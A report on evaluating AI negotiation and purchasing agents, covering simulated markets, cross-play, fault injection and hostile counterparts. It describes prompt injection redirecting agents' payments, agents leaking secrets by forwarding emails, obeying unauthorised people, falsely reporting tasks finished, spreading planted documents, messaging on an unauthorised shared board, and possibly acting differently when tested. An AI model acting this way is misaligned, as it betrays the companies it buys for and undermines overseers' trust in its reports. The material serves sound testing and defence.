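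The customers and businesses are synthetic. One data set covers Mexican restaurants, and the other covers home-improvement contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The businesses differ in price, and only some provide everything the customer wants. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

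A purchase satisfies a customer completely or not at all. The customer's gain is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price paid and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and extra, and 0 otherwise. *V* is the value of a satisfactory purchase, set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. A satisfactory meal is then worth $22. If the agent pays $12 at a suitable restaurant, the customer gains $10. If it pays $9 at a restaurant with no outdoor seating, the customer loses $9. An agent that simply looks for the lowest price can therefore do badly. Adding up the gains of all the customers gives consumer welfare, the main score.

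Bansal and colleagues tested models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They also tested smaller open models from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B) and Alibaba (two Qwen3 models). They ran each experiment five times.

The researchers compared the agents with simple rules to find out where value was lost. With an ordinary text search, the commercial models did better than two of these rules: choosing at random among businesses with the right items, and choosing the cheapest of those businesses. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. So for those two models, most of the loss came from failing to find suitable businesses, and little from questioning or choosing between them.

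### What went wrong in the simulated market

All the models that completed purchases favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same experiments, gives rates for restaurants of 100% for GPT-4o, 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 purchases. The preference for the first offer is clear, but the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

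In Bansal and colleagues' results, the advantage of answering first is as small as 4.5-fold, though they describe it as 10-fold to 30-fold. The lowest figure is for contractors, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

They suggest that the cause may be a limitation in how language models handle a sequence of decisions. But the turn rule could also contribute, because offers arrive one at a time and an agent with one acceptable offer may not know whether a better one is coming. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester can deliver the same offers all at once. If the preference disappears, a buyer can avoid the problem by setting a closing date for quotations and having its agent compare them all afterwards. If the preference remains, the fault is in how the agent compares offers.

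When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but consumer welfare still fell.

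Bansal and colleagues call this a "paradox of choice", but most of the extra results were probably irrelevant to the customer. The data set has three businesses for each customer, generated around that customer's order, so a list of 100 must consist mainly of businesses generated for other customers. The experiment shows that irrelevant results distract these agents, but an agent with 100 suitable suppliers might behave differently. A company that adapts the environment should vary the number of suitable suppliers separately from the length of the list.

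Some agents were also easy to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues had businesses add misleading text to the descriptions that customers' agents read in the search results. Some businesses made up awards or reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. Here, the instruction was to choose one restaurant or avoid its competitors.

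Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often redirected every payment from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3 model to the dishonest business. The larger Qwen3 model paid dishonest businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. A tester should therefore measure manipulation as a share of completed purchases.

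These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Open Agent Bazaar*, Swarms' documentation for a newer marketplace environment, reports that models with stronger general reasoning did not consistently fail less there. The experiments included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Magentic Marketplace would need several changes before it could test the docking-station purchase. Its businesses have list prices but no minimum price in their briefs, so the scorer cannot calculate the seller's surplus. Only businesses can make binding offers, and buyers have to haggle in text. The main score covers only the customers. Bansal and colleagues label each market with one model and do not say which model ran the business agents. If the same model ran both sides, the results do not show how agents from different companies deal with each other, although the environment could support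 such a test.

### Project Deal

Anthropic ran Project Deal in its San Francisco office in December 2025 with 69 employee volunteers, each with a budget of $100. After an interview, each volunteer got an agent with instructions based on their answers. The agents posted items for sale, made offers and closed deals in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The volunteers could not intervene once trading had started. Afterwards, they met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

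In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants generally rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods but no real exchange. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Anthropic could then compare how the same person or item did with each model. Repeating a market this way would work equally well for comparing two versions of a procurement agent.

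The stronger model got better results:

- People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In the real market, the average person took part in 5.4 deals, so this is a large difference.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20.
- A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and for $38 with a Haiku seller, to the same buyer.

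Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the extra $2.45 that a Haiku buyer paid for the same item, so much of it is probably because the two groups bought different goods.

Many participants did not seem to notice the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. Average fairness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, so deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

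This is weaker evidence than the price differences. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Still, a company should not rely on its staff to notice that an agent is getting poor deals, because a buyer who sees one acceptable price cannot know what a better agent would have paid.

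Instructions to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect, though with so few participants it could not rule out a modest effect.

All the agents were versions of Claude, so the experiment compared a stronger and a weaker model from one vendor and did not test how models trained differently by different vendors behave together. Claude's way of making or refusing a concession may work well with another Claude and badly with a model that bargains harder. Two Claude agents may also overlook the same problems. In the ping-pong sale, the buyer's agent mentioned that it was Claude, and the seller's agent welcomed the sale to "a fellow Claude". That is only an anecdote, but an agent from another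 vendor might have responded differently.

Anthropic also set up every agent the same way, from the same kind of interview, so Project Deal could not reveal failures caused by differences between two companies' harnesses, instructions or assumptions. Choosing agents that would reveal such failures is a separate task from building the environment.

### Making the test realistic

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in a real purchase. It might stick more closely to its price limit, or bluff more freely because no real company could lose money. Synthetic data can reveal the test through details such as made-up company names, perfectly round numbers or a supplier with no past orders.

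The tester can check whether a test's artificial appearance affects the agents' behaviour by running each case in two versions. The first uses plainly artificial names and data. The second keeps the same prices, limits and stock but adds the untidy details of a real order, such as earlier correspondence and a purchase-order number. If the buyer's agent exceeds its spending limit in 2% of the artificial runs and 8% of the realistic ones, the artificial test understates the risk. If the rates match, appearance probably has little effect, although the agent might have recognised both versions as tests. Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested can also help, but an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

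Agents can also misjudge their situation. In one Project Deal conversation, a Claude agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person online. A chat channel that looks like one people use may have encouraged this, and a purchasing portal might not. The tester should therefore copy the form of the real channel as well as the content of the orders.

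No simulation removes all these doubts. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm and combining simulations with data from real use. For the docking stations, a company could start with invented orders, then replay past ones. Next, the agents could negotiate a live order while a person approves every binding action. After that, they could complete small orders alone under a low spending limit. Project Deal resembles this last stage because its agents traded real goods, but each person had only $100 to spend.

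### Keeping the test contained

A joint test also has to prevent the agents from affecting anything outside it. An agent with web access could email a real supplier or place a real order. The tester can give the agents payment details that work only in the simulation, redirect their email to a local mailbox and block every network connection except those the test needs. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers is harder to contain because the tester controls only the connection to it, so the vendor has to restrict the agent's other access.

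Containment makes the test less realistic. A procurement agent that normally looks up market prices would fail in an unrealistic way if it had no web access. The tester can instead give it saved copies of the relevant pages, which also keeps the information the same in every run.

The two agents should also be kept separate from each other, sharing only the message channel, the catalogue and the ledger, with no common folder or memory. A tester cannot assume that this separation works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised.

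The log has to cover channels the tester did not plan. It should record every network request and file change, and any text that one agent writes where another can read it, such as a product description or the notes field of an order. The manipulation tests in Magentic Marketplace used such text. The dishonest businesses' descriptions reached the customers' agents before any conversation began.

The tester can also use the invented project name from the reset test here, by putting it in the buyer's brief and searching for it in everything that reaches the seller's agent. If the name arrives without having appeared in the message channel, the agents have another connection. The search would miss a paraphrase or a coded message, so the tester should also look for files and requests that neither agent needed for its task.

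## Choosing the agents to test against

In Project Deal, every agent ran on a version of Claude, and many other bargaining experiments paired a model with a copy of itself. A company that wants to know how its procurement agent will do with real suppliers needs to test it against a wider range of agents. The options differ in how closely they resemble the suppliers' agents, how exactly the tester can repeat a run, and how much they cost.

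| Counterpart | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one's own agent | Low, unless suppliers use the same product | Medium | Low | Finding breaches and deadlocks early |
| Script with fixed rules | Low | High | Very low | Checking one behaviour at a time |
| Simulated opponent with a known hidden type | Medium | High | Some work to build, little to run | Finding out why an agent does badly |
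| Stand-in built on another company's model | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Finding surprises |
| Another vendor's real agent | High | Low, since the vendor can change it | High, and it needs the vendor's consent | Checking a planned pairing |
| Faulty agent | Medium | High | Low | Recovery from technical errors |
| Hostile agent | Depends on the attacker's skill | High for fixed attacks, low for human attackers | Low to high | Security |

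Scripted agents are easy to understand, but an agent can do well against one for the wrong reason. The stand-in seller described earlier always cut its price after three refusals, so a buyer may get a lower price just by continuing to refuse. A real supplier's agent might end the negotiation instead.

### What a copy cannot show

Running an agent against copies of itself is called self-play, and running it against agents built by others is called cross-play. Self-play can reveal crashes, breaches and deadlocks, but it cannot show whether an agent bargains well, because whatever one copy gains on price, the other loses. Averaged over both roles, the agent gets half of the surplus the pair realises, however well it bargains.

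A model's results against other models can differ a lot from its results against copies of itself. *SocialGym* (2026) tests language models in games such as Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves and try to mislead the rest, the villagers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37% against itself, presumably because it was harder to fool as the villagers than the other models were.

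Copies also have the same habits. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model played simple games with no signal to tell them apart. Being alike helped when both had to make the same choice and hurt when they had to make different ones. Two copies negotiating a purchase could both wait for the other to name a price, although either might do fine with a counterpart that tends to name one first.

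### Private conventions

Agents that train together can also develop private conventions, habits that work between them but confuse everyone else. For example, a buyer and a seller might learn in training that a price ending in 99 cents is a final offer. The buyer offers $104.99 for a docking station, the seller accepts, and both score well. A supplier's agent from another vendor would see $104.99 as an ordinary offer and ask for $112. If the buyer then refuses to raise its price because it has already made its final offer, both companies lose the deal.

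Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both win its prize, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine better levers are indistinguishable, so strangers who choose among them at random match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better to choose the tenth lever and get 0.9. Agents trained by self-play never learn this. Each pair settles on one of the nine and scores 1 together, but its members fail when paired with agents from other training runs.

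Hu and colleagues found the same effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, scored out of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on limited hints. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired agents trained with the same method.

| Training method | With its training partner | With other agents from the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
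| Self-play with colours shuffled | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both changes | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods' cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points, but their self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, so a tester who saw only the self-play scores could not have told the methods apart. In one failed pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second card". Shuffling the colours separately for each agent during training, which the paper's title calls "other-play", makes such codes much harder to form.

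Even cross-play can overestimate how well an agent will work with strangers if its partners come from separate training runs of the same design. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play with two of the agents. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, but it scored 9.15 with people. The players were not experts, which would lower any agent's score, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because the same people scored 15.75 with the other-play agent.

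Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when agents meet with no chance to learn each other's habits and each designer assumes that the others have also prepared for strangers. They call it ad hoc teamwork when an agent joins partners of any kind and learns how they behave as it goes. Purchasing is closer to ad hoc teamwork, because a supplier may never have prepared its agent for strangers. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid private conventions fail with partners that use them.

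### Unfamiliar situations

An agent can do poorly with an unfamiliar partner for reasons other than clashing conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. In one kitchen, agents scored 163 with their training partners and 59 with others. Some failed because a partner moved slightly differently and put them in a situation they had never encountered.

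To test this, Gessler and colleagues recorded situations that arose between mismatched partners, then trained new agents, still by self-play, with episodes that began in those situations. In the same kitchen, the cross-play score rose to 140, and the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 104 points to 44. In the two other kitchens with a large gap, the gap fell from 61 points to 8 and from 118 to 71. Gessler and colleagues attribute the failures largely to unfamiliar situations, but in the last kitchen more than half the gap remained.

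A tester can use the same idea to diagnose a failure. The tester starts the docking-station buyer partway through transcripts of other agents' negotiations and lets it continue against a script. If the buyer handles these positions but still fails with the live seller, a clash of conventions is the more likely cause.

Agents do not always do worse with unfamiliar partners. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers did about as well with drivers from other training runs as with their own partners. Language models may also have less trouble with unfamiliar partners than the older Hanabi agents did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in Hanabi when playing with copies of itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored between the two, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary.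 One plausible reason is that language models learn the ordinary meanings of words from human text, so they do not have to invent a code. But a vendor that trains its buyer and seller agents together could create private conventions.

### Scoring agents among strangers

DeepMind's Melting Pot turned this concern into a standard test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes each scenario as a substrate (the game and its rules) combined with a background population of players. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents do not meet the background population until the test. Their score therefore measures how well they deal with new players in a familiar game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios. The researchers avoided much of the work of creating them by training background players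 through trial and error instead of programming each by hand.

The Concordia contest applied the method to language models at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Entrants wrote only the scaffolding. The organisers gave every team the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better one.

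The agents played in text, with a game master deciding what happened after each action. There were five settings:

- contestants on a reality show play short games of trust and conflict
- friends choose which pub to visit
- fruit merchants haggle over prices
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

The organisers ran scenarios in two modes. In resident mode, most players were copies of the entrant's agent and a few came from the background population. This tested whether the copies kept cooperating when a few difficult players joined them. In visitor mode, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to adapt to how the others already behaved. The background players followed recognisable human patterns, such as naive generosity, stubbornness or cooperating only when others do. A purchasing test could similarly include one seller that concedes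 easily, one that never concedes, and one that concedes only after the buyer does.

For the final evaluation, the organisers tested the agents on 14 scenarios that entrants had not seen, and then had the best agents play each other. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as negotiation, persuasion or coordination, but with only 14 scenarios, other differences between the scenarios could explain part of that gap.

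These scores are weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 was small even in 2024. The more lasting result is that several entrants reported much higher scores during development than in the final evaluation, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. A company that tunes its buying agent against the same ten selling agents for months should expect a similar drop, so it should keep some selling agents hidden from its developers.

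### An opponent whose limits the tester knows

When a buyer agent negotiates with a live counterpart, a tester often cannot tell whether a bad price was the buyer's fault. To solve this problem, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built TERMS-Bench, which simulates the opponent. Each opponent has a hidden type, made up of its reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A program makes every decision based on the type and the negotiation history, and a language model only puts these decisions into words.

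When the simulated seller makes a counteroffer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + random noise

The value of λ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for an urgent or conciliatory seller. It also depends on the buyer's recent concessions. For example, if λ were 0.25 and there were no noise, a docking-station seller with a $90 minimum and a last price of $118 would lower its price to $111 and then to $105.75. The seller accepts only offers within its limit, and becomes more willing to accept as the deadline approaches. It can walk away only after several rounds, and only when the current offer is outside its limit.

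Zhang and colleagues created six families of opponents:

| Family | What mainly drives its prices | Its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its own hidden type | Reflect its stance |
| Taciturn | Its own hidden type | Reveal little |
| Expressive | The other agent's recent moves | Reflect its stance |
| Strategic | The other agent's recent moves | Reveal little |
| Stochastic | Hidden type and moves, with more random noise | Weak hints |
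| Adversarial | Hard bargaining | Apply pressure |

Each family appears in three regimes: one where a deal is possible, one where a deal is possible and the opponent is in more of a hurry, and one where no acceptable deal exists. For each family and regime, the agent plays 25 episodes in each of four roles (buyer or seller, opening or responding), which makes 6 × 3 × 25 × 2 × 2 = 1,800 episodes.

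Of the 13 language models tested, all but GPT-4o-mini closed more than 93% of the possible deals. But the share of the surplus those 12 models captured ranged from 52% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the docking-station order, that difference would be worth about $2,600. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, less than a simple program that gave up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. Only Qwen3.6-Plus reached a deal in the no-deal regime, in one of its 600 episodes.

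All 13 models did worse when the opponent's messages honestly reflected its stance. They lost between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of surplus, and the loss was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them erratic. This fits the explanation that chat models tend to accommodate whoever writes to them.

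Because the opponent is a known program, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate the best strategy against it and study why agents fell short. In some runs they gave the agent the exact probability of each of the opponent's possible hidden types, given the negotiation so far. This closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the best strategy and 18% of Grok 4.20's. Telling these two models the opponent's actual type closed nearly all of the remaining gap. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either kind of information, so its problem was acting on it.

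In *Used Car Salesbots?*, by contrast, agents that knew the other side's reservation price still got less than half of the surplus. Their counterparts were language models that could argue back, while the TERMS-Bench formulas respond to prices. A result against one kind of counterpart may therefore not hold against the other.

TERMS-Bench is also limited as a model of real suppliers because offers can move only towards the other side. An agent never faces a seller that withdraws an offer or raises its price. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for 11 models with price data on 831 Amazon products, and the models' ranking stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the ranking does not depend much on the goods. It could still depend on the opponent, because the same program played the other side in both versions.

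### How new is a new opponent?

Testers often claim that an agent can handle unfamiliar counterparts, but a test supports that claim only to the extent that its counterparts differ. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* is an example of a weak test. The paper trained a Qwen model to sell to three buyers at once and concluded that the model's strategy generalised robustly to unseen negotiation styles.

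In training, the seller faced only copies of one buyer model, saved after 60 iterations of the buyer's own training. For the test, the researchers drew each buyer at random from a "diverse" pool of three versions of that same model, saved after 50, 60 and 70 iterations. The pool therefore included the version the seller had trained against. Each test had five buyers, so if every version was equally likely, the seller's chance of meeting at least one familiar buyer was 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

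The researchers also changed four things at once: the buyers, their budgets, the rule for opening offers, and the size of the market. The trained seller's deal rate fell from 82.8% to 70.7%, and nobody can say how much of that drop was due to the buyers. Its average score fell only from 0.58 to 0.54, where 1 is a deal at list price and 0 is no deal. But the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with high reasoning rose from 0.12 to 0.40 without any training on the task, which suggests that the new test was easier. The researchers attribute this to buyers now being able to choose their opening offers, with the richest buyer making the highest one 64% of the time.

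One transcript shows why testing with different buyers would matter. The trained seller kept insisting that it could not go below the list price of $34.99, although its cost was $18.75. The buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. This tactic works well on a buyer that answers a repeated price with a higher bid, but a buyer from another vendor might have ended the negotiation.

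A more convincing test would change only the buyers, using models from several companies and giving them different instructions and harnesses. Changing the instructions alone is easy but adds less variety. *EpiAgent* (2026), for example, uses three personas to vary the style of bargaining, but runs all its methods on the same small Qwen model. To check how different two sellers are, a tester can send both the same series of offers and compare their replies. If the replies are nearly the same, the second seller adds little to the test.

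Other vendors' real agents avoid much of this problem, since their developers made different choices without coordinating. The main drawback, apart from access, is that a vendor can update its agent without notice. To detect this, the tester can run the same few cases at the start and end of each test period. If the agent's behaviour has clearly shifted, the tester should not combine results from before and after the change.

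### Faulty counterparts

A counterpart can also cause trouble by accident. Engineers test for this with fault injection, which means deliberately adding errors and watching how the system responds. The tester can add the errors in the message channel to simulate a faulty seller without changing the seller.

| Fault | Example | What the buyer's agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late message | The seller accepts $105 after the offer has expired | Treat the offer as closed and ask whether the seller still wants the deal |
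| Duplicated message | The same acceptance arrives twice | Record one order |
| Contradictory message | The text says $105 and the price field says $115 | Ask which is right before accepting |
| Malformed message | The quantity or currency is missing | Ask the seller to send the offer again |

If the buyer's agent treats a duplicated acceptance at $105 each as a second order, its company owes another $52,500 for 500 docking stations it does not need. The harness can catch duplicates by their identifiers, but the model usually has to detect messages that contradict themselves. The tester should record whether the harness or the model handled each fault, because replacing the model could remove a protection that nobody knew it provided.

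Lost messages are harder to handle, because a buyer that accepts an offer and hears nothing cannot tell whether the acceptance or the reply went missing. Asking for confirmation helps, but the last confirmation can always get lost too, so no exchange of messages can make both sides certain. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. The companies need to agree whose record is final, and the test should check that both agents consult that record before they order again or buy elsewhere.

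The tester should start with one fault per run and compare each run with the same case without the fault. The comparison can reveal damage that appears later in the run. For instance, an agent might handle a late message correctly but then apologise for the confusion and offer $3 more.

### Hostile counterparts

A hostile counterpart tries to exploit the agent's weaknesses. For a purchasing agent, three kinds of attack matter most: false claims, such as an invented rival buyer; instructions hidden in messages or attached documents; and attempts to get the agent to reveal its price limit. The tester should judge the agent by its actions. An agent that politely acknowledges a false claim still passes if it keeps to its strategy, but it fails if it raises its offer, even after calling the claim suspicious.

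The test also needs honest counterparts that make similar claims. Sometimes a seller does have another buyer, and an agent that treats every such claim as an attack will lose good deals. The tester can run each case twice, once with a true claim and once with a false one. The agent should behave the same way in both runs unless it can check the claim, for instance by asking for a written quotation, in which case the results should differ.

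Skilled people find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave 20 AI researchers two weeks to try to break six agents, four based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, a chat service, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual computers. The report describes 11 cases of failure, and several bear directly on negotiation:

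- An agent refused to reveal an identity number when somebody asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked to forward the email thread that contained it. A buyer's agent could similarly keep its $120 limit secret in conversation and then forward the manager's approval that states it.
- Agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them. Shapira and colleagues concluded that agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively.
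- One agent had made a real mistake, and a researcher used it to demand larger and larger concessions. The agent kept offering more, with no point at which it judged that it had done enough.
- Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.
- An agent passed on a document that an attacker had planted to another agent, without anyone asking it to, and so extended the attacker's influence.

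In one failure that involved no attacker, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare. This is a good reason to add another fault to the list above, in which the channel sends an agent's own message back to it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, but their cases don't show how common they are. Most of the pressure came from people rather than rival agents. The agents also had far more freedom than a procurement agent needs, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. A buying agent that can only send messages and make offers has fewer ways to do damage, but it could still reveal its limit or concede too much.

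The reasons some attacks failed are also worth checking. For example, two agents correctly recognised a fraudulent email, but they confirmed their suspicion through a chat account that the attacker claimed to control. If that claim had been true, the check would have been worthless. A tester who recorded only that the agents resisted would have missed this weakness.

Human attackers are too expensive to use after every change. A company can instead have them attack the agent before launch, turn each successful attack into an automated test, and bring the attackers back after a major change to the model or tools.

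### A mix for the docking-station buyer

For the docking-station buyer, a reasonable division of the runs would be:

| Counterpart | Share of runs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sellers | 10% | After every change |
| Copies of the buyer's agent, with a seller's brief | 5% | After every change |
| Simulated sellers with known types | 25% | Before every release |
| Stand-ins that developers can study | 30% | Before every release |
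| Stand-ins kept from developers | 10% | Before launch and major updates |
| Suppliers' real agents | 10% | Before launch, then regularly |
| Hostile sellers | 10% | Before every release, with human attackers before launch |

These shares are a judgement, since no study has worked out the best mix. Simulated sellers get a large share because they cost little to run and help to explain failures. Their minimum prices could range evenly from $85 to $135, so that 30% of runs have a minimum above the buyer's $120 limit and should end without a deal. The stand-ins should run on at least four companies' models, each with friendly, firm and terse instructions, which gives at least 12 sellers. The hidden group should use models and instructions that none of those sellers use. The tester can add faults to about a tenth of the runs with non-hostile sellers.

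If the tester reports each group separately, the shares do not have to match the company's actual suppliers, because the company can later weight the results by how often it expects to meet each kind of seller. The number of runs each group needs depends on how much the results vary.

The mix of test agents should depend on how the company finds its sellers. If it buys all its docking stations from one supplier under a standing contract, that supplier's real agent should get most of the runs. If the company's agent will search the open web for sellers, the hidden stand-ins and hostile sellers should get a larger share.

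## Running the pairings and reading the results

Running every buyer against every seller can get expensive. It is cheaper to test each agent with one standard partner and assume that two agents that do well in those tests will also do well together. That assumption holds for some results but fails badly for others.

### Separating the buyer, the seller and the pairing

Statisticians split the result of a pairing into four parts:

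result = average + buyer effect + seller effect + interaction effect

The overall average covers all pairings. The buyer effect is the difference between this buyer's average across all sellers and the overall average, and the seller effect is calculated the same way. The interaction effect is what remains of this pairing's result after subtracting the overall average and the buyer and seller effects, so it is specific to this pairing.

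Suppose two buyers' agents, A and B, each negotiate with two sellers' agents, X and Y. The table gives the share of negotiations that fail.

| | Seller X | Seller Y | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Buyer B | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Seller's average | 2% | 21% | 11.5% |

If the tester uses A as the standard buyer and X as the standard seller, B runs only against X and Y runs only against A. Both fail 2% of the time and pass. Nobody runs B against Y. If the effects simply added up, that pairing would fail 2 + 2 − 2 = 2% of the time, but it actually fails 40% of the time. The difference is called the interaction contrast:

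(B–Y − B–X) − (A–Y − A–X) = (40 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 38 percentage points.

Averaging obscures part of this. B's buyer effect is 21 − 11.5 = 9.5 points, and so is Y's seller effect. That leaves an interaction effect of 40 − 11.5 − 9.5 − 9.5 = 9.5 points for B–Y, a quarter of the contrast, because averaging spreads one bad pairing over the whole table. It also makes B look like a poor buyer, although B works well with X. A tester should look at the individual pairings before ranking agents by their averages.

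Whether a smaller interaction appears can depend on the scale used. If A–X fails 2% of the time and A–Y and B–X each fail 6%, adding the two 4-point increases predicts a 10% failure rate for B–Y. Many statistical models instead multiply the effects on the odds of failure, which predicts about 17%. An observed rate of 17% would then be an interaction on the first scale but not on the second. On either scale, the 17% failure rate matters to a company deciding whether to connect B to Y.

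### Five models in both roles

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 each played both buyer and seller against all five models, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 product listings, so no pairing had easier goods than another. This made 15,000 negotiations in total. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings, while no acceptable deal existed in the other 200.

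The models' averages almost entirely predicted how each pairing split the surplus. Buyers got 37.1% of it on average. The predicted buyer's share in a pairing is that buyer's average share plus the average share that seller leaves to buyers, minus 37.1 points.

| Buyer and seller | Predicted buyer's share | Actual buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and itself | 48.4% | 48.5% |
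| o3 and itself | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 | 10.2% | 11.6% |

The first and last rows show the best and worst results for any buyer, and even there the prediction is within 1.5 points. The fit looks slightly better than it is because the averages include the pairings they are used to predict. But for this measure, testing each model against a few partners would have been enough.

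When no profitable deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. o3 never sold at a loss to its own copy. GPT-4.1's average across all five buyers was 2.3%, a fifth of 11.5%, so all 23 of its losing deals must have been with o3, and none came from its 800 negotiations with the other four buyers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 1.9%, a fifth of 9.5%, so its losing deals must all have been with o3 too. A vendor could have tested either seller against its own copy and three other models without seeing any losing deals.

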